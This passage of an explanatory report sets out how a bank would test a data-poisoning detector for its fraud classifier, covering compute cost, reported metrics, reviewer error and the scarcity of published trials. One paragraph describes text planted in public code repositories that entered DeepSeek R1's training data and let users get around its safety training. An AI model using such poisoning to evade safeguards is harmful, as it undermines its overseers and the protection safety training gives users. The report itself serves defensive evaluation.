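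The bank's usual cleaning should include confident learning if it takes little compute to run. Arp and colleagues recommend comparing complex methods with simple ones, because a simple method may be enough and use less compute. If cleaning with confident learning already stops most of the attacks, a new detector that needs much more compute would add little.

With three runs of each version at three hours per run, the two models without poison take 18 hours, and the other four take 36 hours for each attack. Testing four attacks would take 162 hours in total, almost a week on one machine, not counting any training the detector needs. The bank could test different attacks in different weeks or use a second machine.

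### Results the trial should report

A single detection rate would not tell the bank whether to install the detector. The report should include at least these results:

| Result | How the bank would measure it |
|---|---|
| Attack success | share of confirmed frauds with the trigger that each model approves, for every attack and run |
| Poison removed | share of test examples that the detector flags, and share that reviewers then confirm |
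| Accuracy by group | errors on verified payments by country, type of merchant and age of account |
| Reviewer hours | all time spent on flags, including calls to customers |
| Computing cost | extra machine hours in each weekly cycle |
| Delay | extra hours between collecting the last payment and releasing the classifier |

The bank should report each attack's success rate alongside the normal model's rate, and the worst result as well as the average. If nine attacks never succeeded and one always did, the average success rate would be only 10%, but an attacker could use the one that worked.

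Reviewers can mistakenly clear poisoned examples that the detector flagged. If the detector flags 90% of the poisoned test examples and reviewers confirm 80% of those, the bank removes 72%. With 250 test examples, 70 would stay in the training data. The reviewers' error rate is therefore as important as the detector's, and the bank can measure it only if the reviewers do not know which flagged examples are tests.

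With 200 verified payments in a group and accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a two-point drop could go unnoticed. The bank can measure a drop more precisely by combining several weeks of payments and running both the old and new classifiers on them.

If the bank delays the new classifier by two days to review flags, it can estimate the harm afterwards by running the old and new versions on the payments from those two days and counting the frauds that only the new one would have stopped.

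### Missing real attacks and unpublished trials

Real attacks would be a valuable addition to a trial, because test poison is limited to what the trial team can imagine. A few real attacks are public. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, mention extremists who submitted falsely labelled pictures to make Google's image search return an antisemitic result. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. The text became part of the training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and let users get around the model's safety training.

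Poisoning attacks that became known because their results were visible or the attacker made them public may not resemble attacks that stay hidden. They also do not provide poisoned payment records for a bank to use in a trial. A company that discovers an attack should keep the quarantined records, with the evidence of how they arrived, for later trials.

Companies have little reason to publish such results, which could reveal a weakness, show attackers how to avoid the detector, or worry customers. Barriers to using detectors, such as unclear responsibility and tight deadlines, also make trials less likely. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 research papers on attacks and defences and found that only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems. Just over half came with published code, and the team attributes the missing code partly to fear of criticism.

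Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies could give researchers simplified diagrams of their systems or pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government keep the detailed results of its exercises secret but share anonymised lessons among AI companies. They also want legal protection for companies that exchange information about poisoning, because current exemptions from competition law may not cover these exchanges. Their model is the financial industry's existing centre for sharing security information, which a bank could use as a starting point.

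A bank could publish its test plan, the number of attacks, the detection and false-alarm rates, and the hours of work, while keeping the triggers and the threshold secret. Before the trial, it could agree with an outside evaluator to publish these figures whatever the result. Otherwise companies might publish only their successes, and detectors would look more reliable than they are.
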